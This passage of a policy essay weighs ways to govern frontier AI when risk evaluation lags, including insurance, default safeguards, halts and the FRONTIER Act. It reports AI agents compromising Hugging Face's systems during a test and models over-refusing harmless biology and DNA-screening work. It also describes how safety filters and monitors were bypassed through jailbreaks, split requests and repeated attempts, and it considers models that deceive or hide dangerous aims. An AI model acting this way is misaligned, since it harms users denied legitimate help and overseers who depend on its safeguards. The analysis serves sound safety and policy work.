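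A bond that only moved losses from developers to investors would make developers less careful. Reti and Weil therefore propose that riskier developers pay more, according to an index built from safety evaluations and audits. If evaluation lags, that index will be out of date, like any other assessment. The public could still learn from the bonds' price, though. If nobody would buy them at a plausible return, that would suggest investors consider the danger greater than developers or regulators have assumed.

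### Insurers as overseers

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues for insurers over the private verifiers that several American laws and bills would use. Weil compares verifiers paid by their clients to the credit-rating agencies that were too lenient before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer that is too lenient has to pay the resulting claims, and one that is too strict loses the customer. The government would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, which it could do without judging any models.

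Weil's historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark is on billions of products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and Weil argues that this works because their customers are usually the people a faulty product would hurt. But much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who never chose to use it.

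Setting the minimum cover may be harder than Weil suggests. A Harvard College (2026) notice for one of his talks describes insurance requirements that would grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, which someone would have to evaluate. A legislature could instead base the minimum on training compute or the number of users, but these are less precise measures of risk.

Weil also concedes that the argument fails for the most extreme dangers. An insurer with a $2 billion policy loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger one. Weil wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments, with liability for false ones, and wants public oversight of risks that the premium doesn't reflect. He expects insurers to reduce the extreme risks anyway, because tighter security, stronger containment and closer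 monitoring help against both small and large disasters. That is plausible for theft of a model's weights, but less so for a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do something drastic, because such a model would cause few small claims.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are much more sceptical because of what happened in cyber insurance. Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers had little data. Insurers' long questionnaires for assessing customers often missed how a company had set up its defences. Premiums depended mostly on a company's revenue and industry, so better security earned little or no discount. Insurers that wanted to look more closely feared losing customers to competitors that asked fewer questions.

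Some of what insurers did may have made things worse. After an attack, the lawyers they supplied sometimes kept investigators' findings out of the record so that nobody could use them in court. This lowered the customer's liability but made it harder for anyone to learn from the attack. Trout agrees that this happens and recommends strict liability as part of the solution, because a company that must pay regardless of fault has less to gain from hiding its mistakes.

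### Insurers' record in other industries

The most encouraging evidence comes from large, rare accidents. Trout's review finds that insurance tends to reduce catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but has sometimes increased small, frequent pollution. This makes sense because insurers take more trouble over one policy that could cost them hundreds of millions of dollars than over thousands of small ones. Research on environmental damage also finds that firms with too few assets take too little care, and that compulsory insurance can help.

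American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges higher premiums for those with worse results. Its ratings correlate with the government regulator's findings. A 1981 study used premiums to infer that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. The latest government-commissioned estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. The later accident record was closer to the insurers' figure, even though they had almost no accidents to go on when they made their estimate.

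The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's own oversight body, shows how much influence private inspectors can have. Companies must be members of the institute to join the industry's mutual insurer. In one case, after a company ignored warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

The evidence from cars and factories is harder to interpret. American insurers paid for crash tests and lobbied for airbags, and deaths per mile fell by 90% over the twentieth century. Workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after states had made employers clearly liable and insurers had sent in safety engineers. But roads, medicine and machinery also improved in those years, so insurers were not responsible for all of the improvement in safety. More careful studies have had mixed results. One found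 strong evidence that drivers take less care once they have insurance, while another found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer.

Trout and the sceptics disagree most about cyber insurance. Trout points out that it has been profitable. In 2017, the year of NotPetya, insurers paid out only 32.4% of the cyber premiums they collected. Schwarcz and Wolff emphasise the wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020, which surprised insurers and led them to double or triple many premiums. Trout blames the pandemic for much of that and adds that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and require basic protections such as multi-factor authentication.

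Insurers' profits show that they charged enough in total, partly because they excluded so much, but not that anyone became safer. Like nuclear power, frontier AI would give an insurer a few very large customers, each worth close attention. But like cybersecurity, it involves constantly changing technology and intelligent adversaries who adapt to every defence. The nuclear evidence is therefore a reason to try a specialised insurer, but a weak reason to expect the same results.

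### Pricing without a record of losses

Insurers have often covered new risks without data on past losses. Weil notes that they insured satellites before any satellite had a loss history and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. An insurer needs a price at which it is willing to offer cover, and it can set that price high where the evidence is thin. AI policies would run for a year and cover everything a developer does, and insurers would reprice them after a major training run or a decision to publish a model's weights. Developers that were hard to assess would pay more, which would give them a reason to be transparent.

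A high premium on its own only discourages activity. To encourage care, the premium has to fall when the developer becomes safer. Suppose better security costs a developer $5 million a year and cuts its expected claims from $10 million to $4 million. If the insurer can see the improvement, it can lower the premium by $6 million, leaving the developer $1 million a year better off. If the insurer can't see it, the premium stays the same and the developer loses $5 million. Shavell argues that where insurers can't observe care, compulsory insurance makes incentives worse, because policyholders no longer pay for their own accidents. In some such cases, banning liability insurance might be better.

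Trout replies that a crude premium based on a company's size and how widely people use its models would still slow a reckless race, and that insurers can refuse to cover a company without certain protections. This is a reasonable answer if the danger grows with the scale of the business, but it would do little about a dangerous experiment inside a small laboratory.

If risk evaluation never catches up, insurers could still give discounts for practices that auditors can check, such as restricting who can copy a model's weights. They couldn't offer a reliable discount for models that are less inclined to deceive people, because nobody would be able to identify those models in time.

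Researchers should be able to test how well insurers judge safety. There are too few frontier developers for a statistical test, but hundreds of companies run AI agents. Several insurers could rate the same companies independently, and researchers could compare the ratings with the incidents that occurred over the next two years. If the worst-rated hundred companies had 30 serious incidents and the best-rated hundred had 10, that would suggest insurers can detect real differences in risk. If the numbers were about equal, premiums would in effect be based on a company's size rather than its safety. A simpler check is to ask insurers for quotes on the same policy. If one quotes $5 million and another $50 million, at least one of them has misjudged the risk.

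Both sides agree that researchers would need reliable incident reports for this. Schwarcz and Wolff think governments wasted two decades by leaving insurers to collect data on cyberattacks, and they would rather governments emphasize reporting, as California does, than create new liability. Trout also supports mandatory transparency, as a way to make insurance work.

### Proving that a model did it

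A court can't make a developer pay for harm that it didn't cause. If an attacker uses a model to find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it, Schwarcz and Wolff point out, the victim may never know that AI played any part. Suppose victims can trace only a fraction *q* of the harm back to the developer. Its expected liability is then

*q* × *p* × (the smaller of *H* and *W*)

For the firm with a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, a *q* of one half reduces the expected payment from $10 million to $5 million, while the expected harm is $100 million. Courts could double the damages in the cases they can trace, but this would not increase the payment if the original damages already took everything the developer owned.

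Showing that an attacker used the model isn't always enough to hold the developer liable, because the developer can argue that the attack would have succeeded without it. Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If attackers of a certain type succeed 2% of the time without the model and 5% of the time with it, the model accounts for 60% of the successes and the victim should win. If they succeed 3% of the time without the model and still 5% with it, the model accounts for only 40%, and every victim could lose even though the model was responsible for two successful attacks in every hundred attempts. Getting these percentages requires the kind of slow comparison that evaluators struggle to finish before release, though for a trial it can be finished later.

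Causation is easiest to prove when a model acts on its own from its developer's servers. If it escapes during a test and breaks into other companies' systems, the developer probably has records of what it did, and lawmakers could require developers to keep such records. They could also have courts presume that the model caused the harm if the records are missing. These rules would not help with an open-weight model running on someone else's computer, because the developer would have no records of what it did.

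If many companies' trading agents together cause a market crash, a court may be unable to determine whose agent was responsible. Trout accepts that liability, and therefore insurance, will always work poorly for harms that no single party caused. Harms that take years to appear are also a problem. Workers who breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later, and an AI start-up that causes a similarly delayed harm may no longer exist when the victims find out.

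Investigators could measure *q* for some of these cases with staged incidents. One team would break into a set of test networks, using a known AI model in half of the attacks and none in the rest, and a second team would try to identify which attacks involved a model and whose it was. If the second team correctly identified the model in 18 of 20 attacks and rarely blamed one wrongly, strict liability would have a sound basis for this kind of harm. If it succeeded in only 4 of 20, most victims would have nobody to sue, and insurers would face few claims however dangerous the model was.

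## Safeguards required of every model

Even the strictest liability rule does little for a victim who can't trace an attack to a model. Default safeguards are meant to prevent the attack, and a developer may drop one only after someone has shown that the model is safe without it. An if-then rule, by contrast, puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is dangerous.

The two rules differ only while nobody knows the answer. Suppose a safeguard costs *c* a month, the model has a probability *p* of being dangerous, and the safeguard would prevent harm of *h* a month if it is. Using the safeguard while evaluators work is worthwhile if

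*p* > *c* / *h*

A filter that costs $1 million a month and would prevent $100 million of harm is worth having if the probability of that harm is above 1%. If the filter costs $50 million a month, the probability has to exceed 50%. The developer of a harmless model pays for unnecessary protection for two months if evaluation lags by that long, and for as long as the model matters if the lag is permanent. Lawmakers still need to estimate the probability *p* and size *h* of the harm, but a very rough estimate is enough when the safeguard is cheap.

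Proposals for default safeguards fall into four groups:

- protections on the model, such as guarding its weights and filtering out dangerous requests;
- protections on access, such as identity checks and staged release, in which a few trusted users get the model before everyone else;
- protections on society, such as screening DNA orders and repairing software faster;
- a halt to training above some limit until the developer can show that going further is safe.

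### Locks and filters

The case for guarding every model's weights by default is that nobody can recall a stolen copy, and that the security measures are much the same whatever the model can do. Anthropic applied more than 100 security controls to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights and an early version of a limit on how fast data can leave its secure systems. Because the weight files are large, such a limit makes them slow to copy out. If the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were 20 gigabytes a day, copying them would take 50 days, which would give the company time to notice.

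Default safeguards cannot provide perfect security. Anthropic (2026) cites a report in which RAND, a research institute, judged a security standard meant to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations "currently not possible".

The filters are smaller AI models, called classifiers, that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company lists prohibited, borderline and clearly permissible uses, generates artificial examples of each, and trains the classifiers on them.

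Safety classifiers have quickly come to need less computation and refuse fewer conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an early version refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05%. Its system checks every exchange with a classifier that needs very little computation and sends only the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more. The final system used a fortieth of the computation of the single classifier the work started from, which had used about 50% more than the older design. If the older design added 23.7%, the new one adds about 1%. With so little added computation and so few refusals, a default filter against a narrow, very severe danger is easy to justify.

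### Who is asking

A filter can't distinguish a malicious user from a legitimate one who makes the same request. Penetration testers, for example, break into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Anthropic says it intends its Claude Fable 5 model to block this work until the company has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. The strongest argument for identity checks is that they supply facts about the user that testing the model can't reveal.

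Developers already run such checks. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, anyone logged in can start using a model's advanced hacking abilities, but people who frequently use the riskier ones must verify their identity. Anthropic exempts some organisations from particular filters after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its rules.

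Staged release gives a company more time to find a model's dangers while they can still be fixed. If a thousand vetted users work with a model for three months before ten million people get it, they will find some of its dangers, but not those that appear only when half an economy depends on it. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. OpenAI first offered Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defensive work afterwards.

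Identity checks are still crude. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The public got the model back 19 days later. The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers who bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to find software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated that demonstration with other models, and every one it tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Restricting one company's model therefore achieved very little, which is a good argument for applying default safeguards to all comparable models.

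### Decisions made in doubt

Developers have adopted some of these protections without knowing whether they needed them. The first case was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) without having determined that the model required it. ASL-3 protections are meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing a model, and to stop the model from helping people with weapons of mass destruction. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had seen. Anthropic had already decided to apply the protections to its next top model, partly to have them ready before they were needed and partly to start finding their faults. It reserved the right to remove them later.

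OpenAI made a similar decision on 5 February 2026, when it applied its High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, because it couldn't rule out High capability in hacking. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking benchmarks and completed 80% of the simulated network attacks, up from 53% for the previous version. But OpenAI considers such scores necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the simulated targets lack active defenders. In tests by the security firm Irregular, the model solved none of the challenges in a harder set of multi-stage attacks.

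Both companies changed how they treated an unclear result, but test results still determined which models got the protection, so neither decision was a true default. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model it tested alongside Opus 4, did not come close to the threshold. GPT-5.2-Codex had missed the High rating because it was too inconsistent.

Neither developer has withdrawn its precautionary safeguards. OpenAI extended the High cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the firm finding on Astra in September confirmed that summer's precaution. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. This doesn't prove that Opus 4 needed them. Anthropic says its evidence on biological weapons is still ambiguous, even after it supported a large laboratory trial, because such studies take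 so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. For that danger, at least, evaluation seems to lag permanently behind the models in Anthropic's experience.

Both companies did narrow the details of their requirements. In the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic stopped requiring its security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. OpenAI said with GPT-5.3-Codex that its framework was ambiguously worded, and that it had meant to require safeguards for internal use only if a model with High cyber capability could also work autonomously for long periods.

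The clearest partial reversal concerns Fable 5, which Anthropic launched with almost all biology questions blocked. In this case the company had evidence of danger but did not yet have a filter precise enough to separate harmful questions from harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new filter, introduced in August, cut the number of blocked requests by about 85%. The company estimates that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The model's successor, Fable 5.1, still blocks some harmless requests as a precaution, though fewer than Fable 5 did at launch.

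Companies can withdraw voluntary commitments, however. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up that unconditional promise. It now recommends that every frontier developer should have to make "a strong argument" that its models won't cause a catastrophe, but it commits to delaying its own models only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research. It argues that if careful companies stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace. GovAI thinks being honest about this is better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't honour, but worries that others will use the change as an excuse.

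Anthropic also found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for getting anyone else to act. This is probably the best reason to put the default into law. A company can choose to be careful because it is uncertain, but it can hardly expect its rivals to accept the same burden for that reason unless a rule requires them to.

### Refused requests and lost research

Anthropic describes the cost of ASL-3 to its business as reasonable, without giving a figure. Safeguards also burden users, some far more than others. In June 2026 a pseudonymous tester, seconds0, put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 for *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. The filter blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The test was small and predates the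 August update, but it shows why the share of harmless requests blocked across all traffic can look tiny even when a biology teacher finds the model useless.

OpenAI's cyber monitor had a similar problem with difficult cases. On a test set full of borderline requests and past failures, only 24.1% of the model answers the monitor flagged were real violations, and it missed 11% of the answers it should have caught. OpenAI chose this balance because it preferred false alarms to missed attacks. False alarms should be much less common for ordinary users, since the test left out easy cases.

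A model that refuses more prompts is not necessarily safer. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts in matched sets of three. Each set described the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was the best at refusing the riskiest prompts while answering the harmless ones, but ranked seventh in total refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 was 65% worse than earlier versions at making this distinction, and no better at detecting the risky prompts.

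Weidener and colleagues also point out that when an AI agent runs a long series of laboratory design steps, a refusal at any step stops the whole job. If each of 20 steps has an independent 2% chance of being refused, about a third of the jobs will fail.

Developers can soften the effect of these blocks. Fable 5 passes a blocked biology question to a less capable model, so the user usually gets some answer. But Anthropic admitted in August that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology or drug development, where the overlap with weapons work is greatest. For example, scientists developed captopril, a common blood-pressure drug, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic has a programme that gives verified life scientists more permissive safeguards on several of its models. This is a reasonable remedy for people at established institutions,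 but it does little for a student or a small laboratory that can't pass the checks.

Safeguards also affect AI research. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's disclosure that it limits the model's effectiveness on requests about frontier model development, such as building the software for large training runs. Independent researchers who want to study how training produces dangerous behaviour may need such help.

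### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't guard them, filter requests on other people's computers, or check who is making those requests. A law that required these protections of every model would therefore ban open-weight release for any model it covered. Supporters of open release object that this would take models away from people who have done nothing wrong and leave a few companies to decide who may use or study the technology. They can add that nobody has shown most of these models to be dangerous, but default safeguards would apply until a model is shown to be safe.

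One compromise is to exempt any model that is no more capable than those already in circulation, since another such model adds little risk. But this requires comparing the models, and a model that looks equal in tests may not be. Another compromise is to allow publication only after a year of closed use. Lawmakers could set this waiting period without evaluating any models, and it helps if problems emerge within the year, but many open models would be obsolete by the time they were published.

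### Dangers nobody listed

A default filter still requires some risk evaluation. Someone has to decide which kinds of harm it should block, though not whether a given model can cause them. Anthropic's first ASL-3 filters covered only biological weapons, a choice that rested on years of earlier analysis. Lawmakers could limit the list of blocked harms to those that are severe and hard to reverse, but the list would still include only dangers they had already thought of.

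A filter can miss even a listed danger if an attacker splits a campaign into small requests that each look harmless, a risk OpenAI calls under-studied. The UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to find a general method of getting around the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor. The method worked on 78% of the institute's test requests when the attacker could try each one up to 200 times.

Some safeguards work without a list of the dangers a model might pose. Securing a model's weights against theft keeps a thief from using them for any purpose. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can also withdraw it, as Anthropic did within hours or days of the government's order in June. Requiring developers to be able to shut a model off would protect against many unforeseen dangers, provided that someone noticed the harm in time and the model hadn't already spread beyond the developer's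 control.

### A halt above a limit

Filters and identity checks protect against outsiders, but not against a model with aims of its own that causes harm inside the company while it is still in training. This is the main argument for a halt. Nobody can put a bound on what such a model might do, and some of the possible harm is irreversible, so supporters of a halt don't want to train one to find out. A regulator can apply a limit on training compute before the model exists. A halt that binds everyone also keeps careful companies from falling behind, though regulators would need to check compliance, perhaps through the chips.

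Halting the development of larger models would cost far more than requiring a filter, because everyone would lose whatever those models would have done for medicine, science and the economy. Suppose a halt costs the world $1 trillion a year and would avert a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. The halt is worthwhile if the yearly chance of that catastrophe exceeds 1%. Someone who puts the chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 0.01% will disagree about whether to halt, and if evaluation always lags, no test will settle the matter in time. A halt may also only postpone the danger unless researchers use the time to reduce it.

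The condition for ending the halt matters just as much. If developers must prove a model safe and nobody can, the halt becomes permanent. OpenAI used a more practical condition in the summer of 2026. After its agents compromised Hugging Face's systems during a test, it paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted the biggest on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place for the training environment. Inspectors can check isolation, monitoring and network controls without knowing what the model will be able to do. But a well-isolated training run can still produce a dangerous model, so people who want a halt mainly because they worry about the model's possible aims will find this condition too weak.

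### Defences outside the model

A company that makes DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens before it ships anything. The check works the same way whether the customer got the design from a textbook or from a model, including one that was filtered, stolen or free to download. Goemans and colleagues count such measures as societal resilience, which they recommend because other forms of governance can't eliminate the risk. They note that the US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy from companies with robust screening. That requirement doesn't cover buyers without federal funding, so a terrorist could still look for a company that doesn't screen.

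Faster software repair also protects an organisation that doesn't know which model its attackers are using. Suppose attackers need ten days to turn a public report of a flaw into a working attack. An organisation that installs the repair 30 days after the report is exposed for 20 days, and one that installs it after seven days is not exposed at all. If a new model cuts the attackers' time to three days, the slower organisation is exposed for 27 days and the faster one for four.

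These defences still depend on knowing roughly what AI can do. For example, Mythos 5.1 partly succeeded at designing DNA fragments that evade screening, which is a reason to improve the screening. That finding will remain useful against later models from any developer. Research for this purpose can take longer because the danger may last for decades, while any one model matters for only a few months. A two-year study could still help decide how to screen DNA, even though it would be too late to help decide whether to release a model.

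Defenders also benefit from the abilities that make models dangerous. OpenAI offers its automated security researcher free to some open-source projects, and during testing Astra found two previously unknown flaws, which the company was reporting to the software's maintainers. Filters inside a model can therefore interfere with defences outside it. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which models had to screen 200 stand-in sequences, half representing toxins and half harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to look at 94 of them, including 57 of the toxin stand-ins, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Without an exemption for the people who do the screening, a default filter would weaken one of the few defences that work against every model.

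## Whether these designs really do without evaluation

None of the six designs removes the need for risk evaluation entirely, though all were meant to let regulators act before anyone knew what a model could do. Somebody still has to pick a compute threshold, list the dangers a filter should block or set a price for insurance, and each choice depends on a belief about how AI causes harm. The designs differ in how specific that belief has to be and how soon somebody has to get it right.

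### Knowing a model and knowing a class

A fire code requires two exits from any large theatre. The official who enforces it doesn't assess each play or its audience, but the rule exists because people learned that crowds die at blocked exits. AI rules can draw on two kinds of knowledge. A model finding concerns a single model, such as whether it can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and is mostly useful while that model matters. Class knowledge concerns a whole group of models, companies or attacks, such as the fact that anyone who steals a model's weights can strip out its refusals.

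Class knowledge can still be useful under permanent lag because it usually holds for longer, though it can also come late. If a study takes *S* years and its result holds for *D* years from the start of the study, regulators get *D* − *S* years of use from it. The results of a two-year study of how people evade DNA screening might hold for ten years. A study of how much compute a dangerous ability requires goes out of date much faster. At the illustrative rate used earlier, where the requirement falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, a figure measured at the start of a one-year study is 2.8 times too high when the study comes out.

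A rule that depends on findings about a model can protect people even if evaluation never catches up, provided it requires the finding only to lift a duty. Default safeguards work this way, so the duty stays in place if nobody ever makes the finding.

### Where the judgement returns

Setting a compute or spending threshold and keeping it current requires knowledge about models as a class. That knowledge is enough if crossing the threshold triggers fixed duties, such as securing the model weights, but not if crossing it only triggers tests.

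A location check on chips requires a judgement about which countries may have them. A cap on how many chips may work together requires choosing a number, which raises the same question as choosing a compute threshold. A chip that ran only approved workloads would require the most judgement, because someone would have to assess each training run before it began.

Checking that a company followed its safety plan needs no model finding, but judging whether the plan is adequate for a new model does.

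Strict liability requires no finding about a model's risk until trial. Negligence and punitive damages reintroduce the need for evaluation, because both depend on what the developer could have known about the risk when it trained or released the model. An insurer needs a finding about a particular model only if it wants to charge less for safer ones.

Default safeguards need class knowledge to choose the list of dangers, and a model finding only when a developer wants an exemption.

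Each family therefore has a version that needs only knowledge about a class of models and a version that needs a timely finding about a particular model. Fixed duties above a threshold, location checks, chip caps, audits of conduct, strict liability with a flat insurance requirement, and default safeguards can all work even if evaluation never catches up, though they will reflect any errors in what is known about the class. Workload approval, judgements of adequacy, premiums that track a model's safety, and thresholds that only select models for testing all need evaluation to keep up. Lawmakers who choose a family because they distrust evaluation could therefore adopt a version that depends on it.

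### One model's path through the FRONTIER Act

U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, is a House bill that combines several of these designs. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write its detailed rules. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill-tracking page, the bill has been pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee since 23 July 2026.

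The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained one or started to is a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Developers in each higher tier have the duties of the tier below and additional ones.

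Suppose a company called Ashdown has taken in $7 billion and spent $12 billion on AI development in those 36 months, and it trains a model called Heron with 3 × 10^26 operations.

| Step | What happens | Does it need a finding about risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Heron's training run exceeds 10^26 | Class knowledge, to set the line |
| Tier | Ashdown's revenue and spending make it "very large" | Class knowledge, to set the amounts |
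| Safety framework | Ashdown sets its own risk thresholds, assesses Heron against them and decides whether to release it or use it internally | Yes, about Heron |
| Security | Ashdown protects Heron's weights as its framework promises | No, unless the framework ties protection to test results |
| Transparency report | Ashdown publishes its risk assessments when it releases Heron | Yes, but the report can be inconclusive |
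| Yearly audit | An outside auditor checks whether Ashdown followed its framework | No |
| Licensed verifier | A verifier reports at least every six months on whether Ashdown's safeguards are adequate | Yes, about Heron |
| Incident report | Ashdown tells the Under Secretary within 72 hours if, say, someone steals the weights | Mostly no |
| Provisional emergency order | The Secretary of Commerce halts or restricts Heron for up to 45 days | Yes, a preliminary one |
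| Final emergency order | The halt continues for 90 days and is renewable | Yes, a written one, repeated at each renewal |

The steps that don't require a finding about the model are useful. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. Theft of the weights and any loss of control both count, whereas California counts loss of control only if someone is hurt or killed. The exception in the table is a model that deceives its developer, which the bill, like California, counts only if the deception shows increased catastrophic risk. The bill is weaker on whistleblowers, another source of early warning. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that it gives them no way to report violations.

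Under the bill itself, Ashdown can release Heron without the verifier's approval, although later regulations could specify when Ashdown must take corrective action. The decision to release therefore depends on Ashdown's own tests, as it does under the companies' voluntary policies.

### What the verifier would have to know

The verifier has the hardest task in the bill, which is to judge whether Ashdown's safeguards are "acceptable". The bill defines safeguards as acceptable if they are good enough for Heron's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. If the expected benefits are worth $20 billion and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the safeguards are acceptable only if the chance of catastrophe is below 2%. One competent expert might put that chance at 0.1% and another at 10%, which would leave the verifier with no way to decide.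 People would also disagree about the benefits.

The licensing rules make this worse. The Under Secretary may license a verifier only after finding that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure acceptable safeguards in the models it assesses. She must revoke the licence if new technology makes the verifier's methods obsolete. Very large developers get at least a year to hire a verifier after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for clients. If evaluation always lags, an honest Under Secretary would license nobody and the duty to hire one would never begin, while a more lenient one would license verifiers whose favourable reports were weak evidence of acceptable safeguards.

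Some supporters of licensed verifiers concede most of this. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, gives "the tests don't exist yet" as the reason to license private verifiers instead of just funding the government's own testers. The hope is that a guaranteed market will draw money and talent into the science of measurement. That is a reasonable bet that evaluation will catch up, but it is a poor plan if evaluation can't. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules. It describes the blueprint as a sequence with unstated prerequisites, because the severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that nobody has developed.

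The verifier also examines governance and monitoring, which it can assess without determining what Heron can do, and it must state the limits of its assessment.

### Forty-five days to find out

The emergency powers come closest to allowing for late evidence. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before any technical assessment exists, and without notice if the danger is too imminent to give it. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day.

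But the provisional order ends after 45 days at most, and the Secretary can't issue another on the same facts. To keep Heron restricted, she must make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk before it ends. If Ashdown asks for a hearing, the Secretary must also show that adequate evidence supports the order. The final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time. If the evidence is still missing when an order ends, Ashdown can carry on.

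Whether 45 days is enough depends on the danger. OpenAI took 25 days to get from its first alarm about Astra's hacking ability to a firm finding, but a laboratory trial on biological weapons would take longer than 45 days. The Secretary might still be able to issue a final order without laboratory results, because the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk rather than a proven capability, and a court could overturn the order only on fairly narrow grounds, such as that it was arbitrary. A bold Secretary could treat persistent uncertainty about a severe danger as enough, but the word "imminent" makes that difficult, and a cautious Secretary would probably let the temporary order lapse.

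If evaluation permanently lags, a better order would last until Ashdown met conditions that inspectors could check, such as isolating Heron from outside networks. The bill partly allows this, because an order must state the criteria for ending it, and those criteria can refer to specific safeguards. But meeting the criteria only ends an order early. An order that Ashdown ignored would still expire, although Ashdown would owe large fines.

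### A threshold that can only rise

The Under Secretary may raise the bill's thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but the bill gives her no power to lower them. She must review them at least every two years, solely to decide whether an increase is warranted. Any change takes effect at least 180 days after publication.

Suppose another company, which has never trained a model as large as Heron, uses better algorithms to match it with a model called Wren. If algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year, an illustrative rate, Wren would need 10^26 operations after about 13 months, or about 3.8 × 10^25 after two years. It would be as dangerous as Heron but fall outside the bill. The company would not be a frontier developer however much it spent, because the spending tiers apply only to developers that have already crossed the compute line. The bill would not require a transparency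 report, audit or incident report from the company, and it would stop states from imposing their own versions of those rules.

The emergency powers would usually not cover Wren either, since they apply to frontier models. An order against Heron can extend to later models trained substantially on its outputs, but it binds only Ashdown, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It might therefore not apply to an unconnected person who had copied Heron's answers.

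This conflicts with the bill's own criterion, which requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers all models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others. She must take better algorithms into account, and if these made models at 4 × 10^25 dangerous, the criterion would require a lower threshold than she has the power to set. It is also unclear whether she could reverse an earlier increase.

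One argument for the one-way rule is that companies can plan more easily if officials can't extend the law to them without a vote in Congress. Another is that training runs are growing, so without increases the threshold would eventually cover many ordinary models. Rep. Lori Trahan's summary describes the rulemaking authority as narrow. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, praises the bill for sparing smaller innovators.

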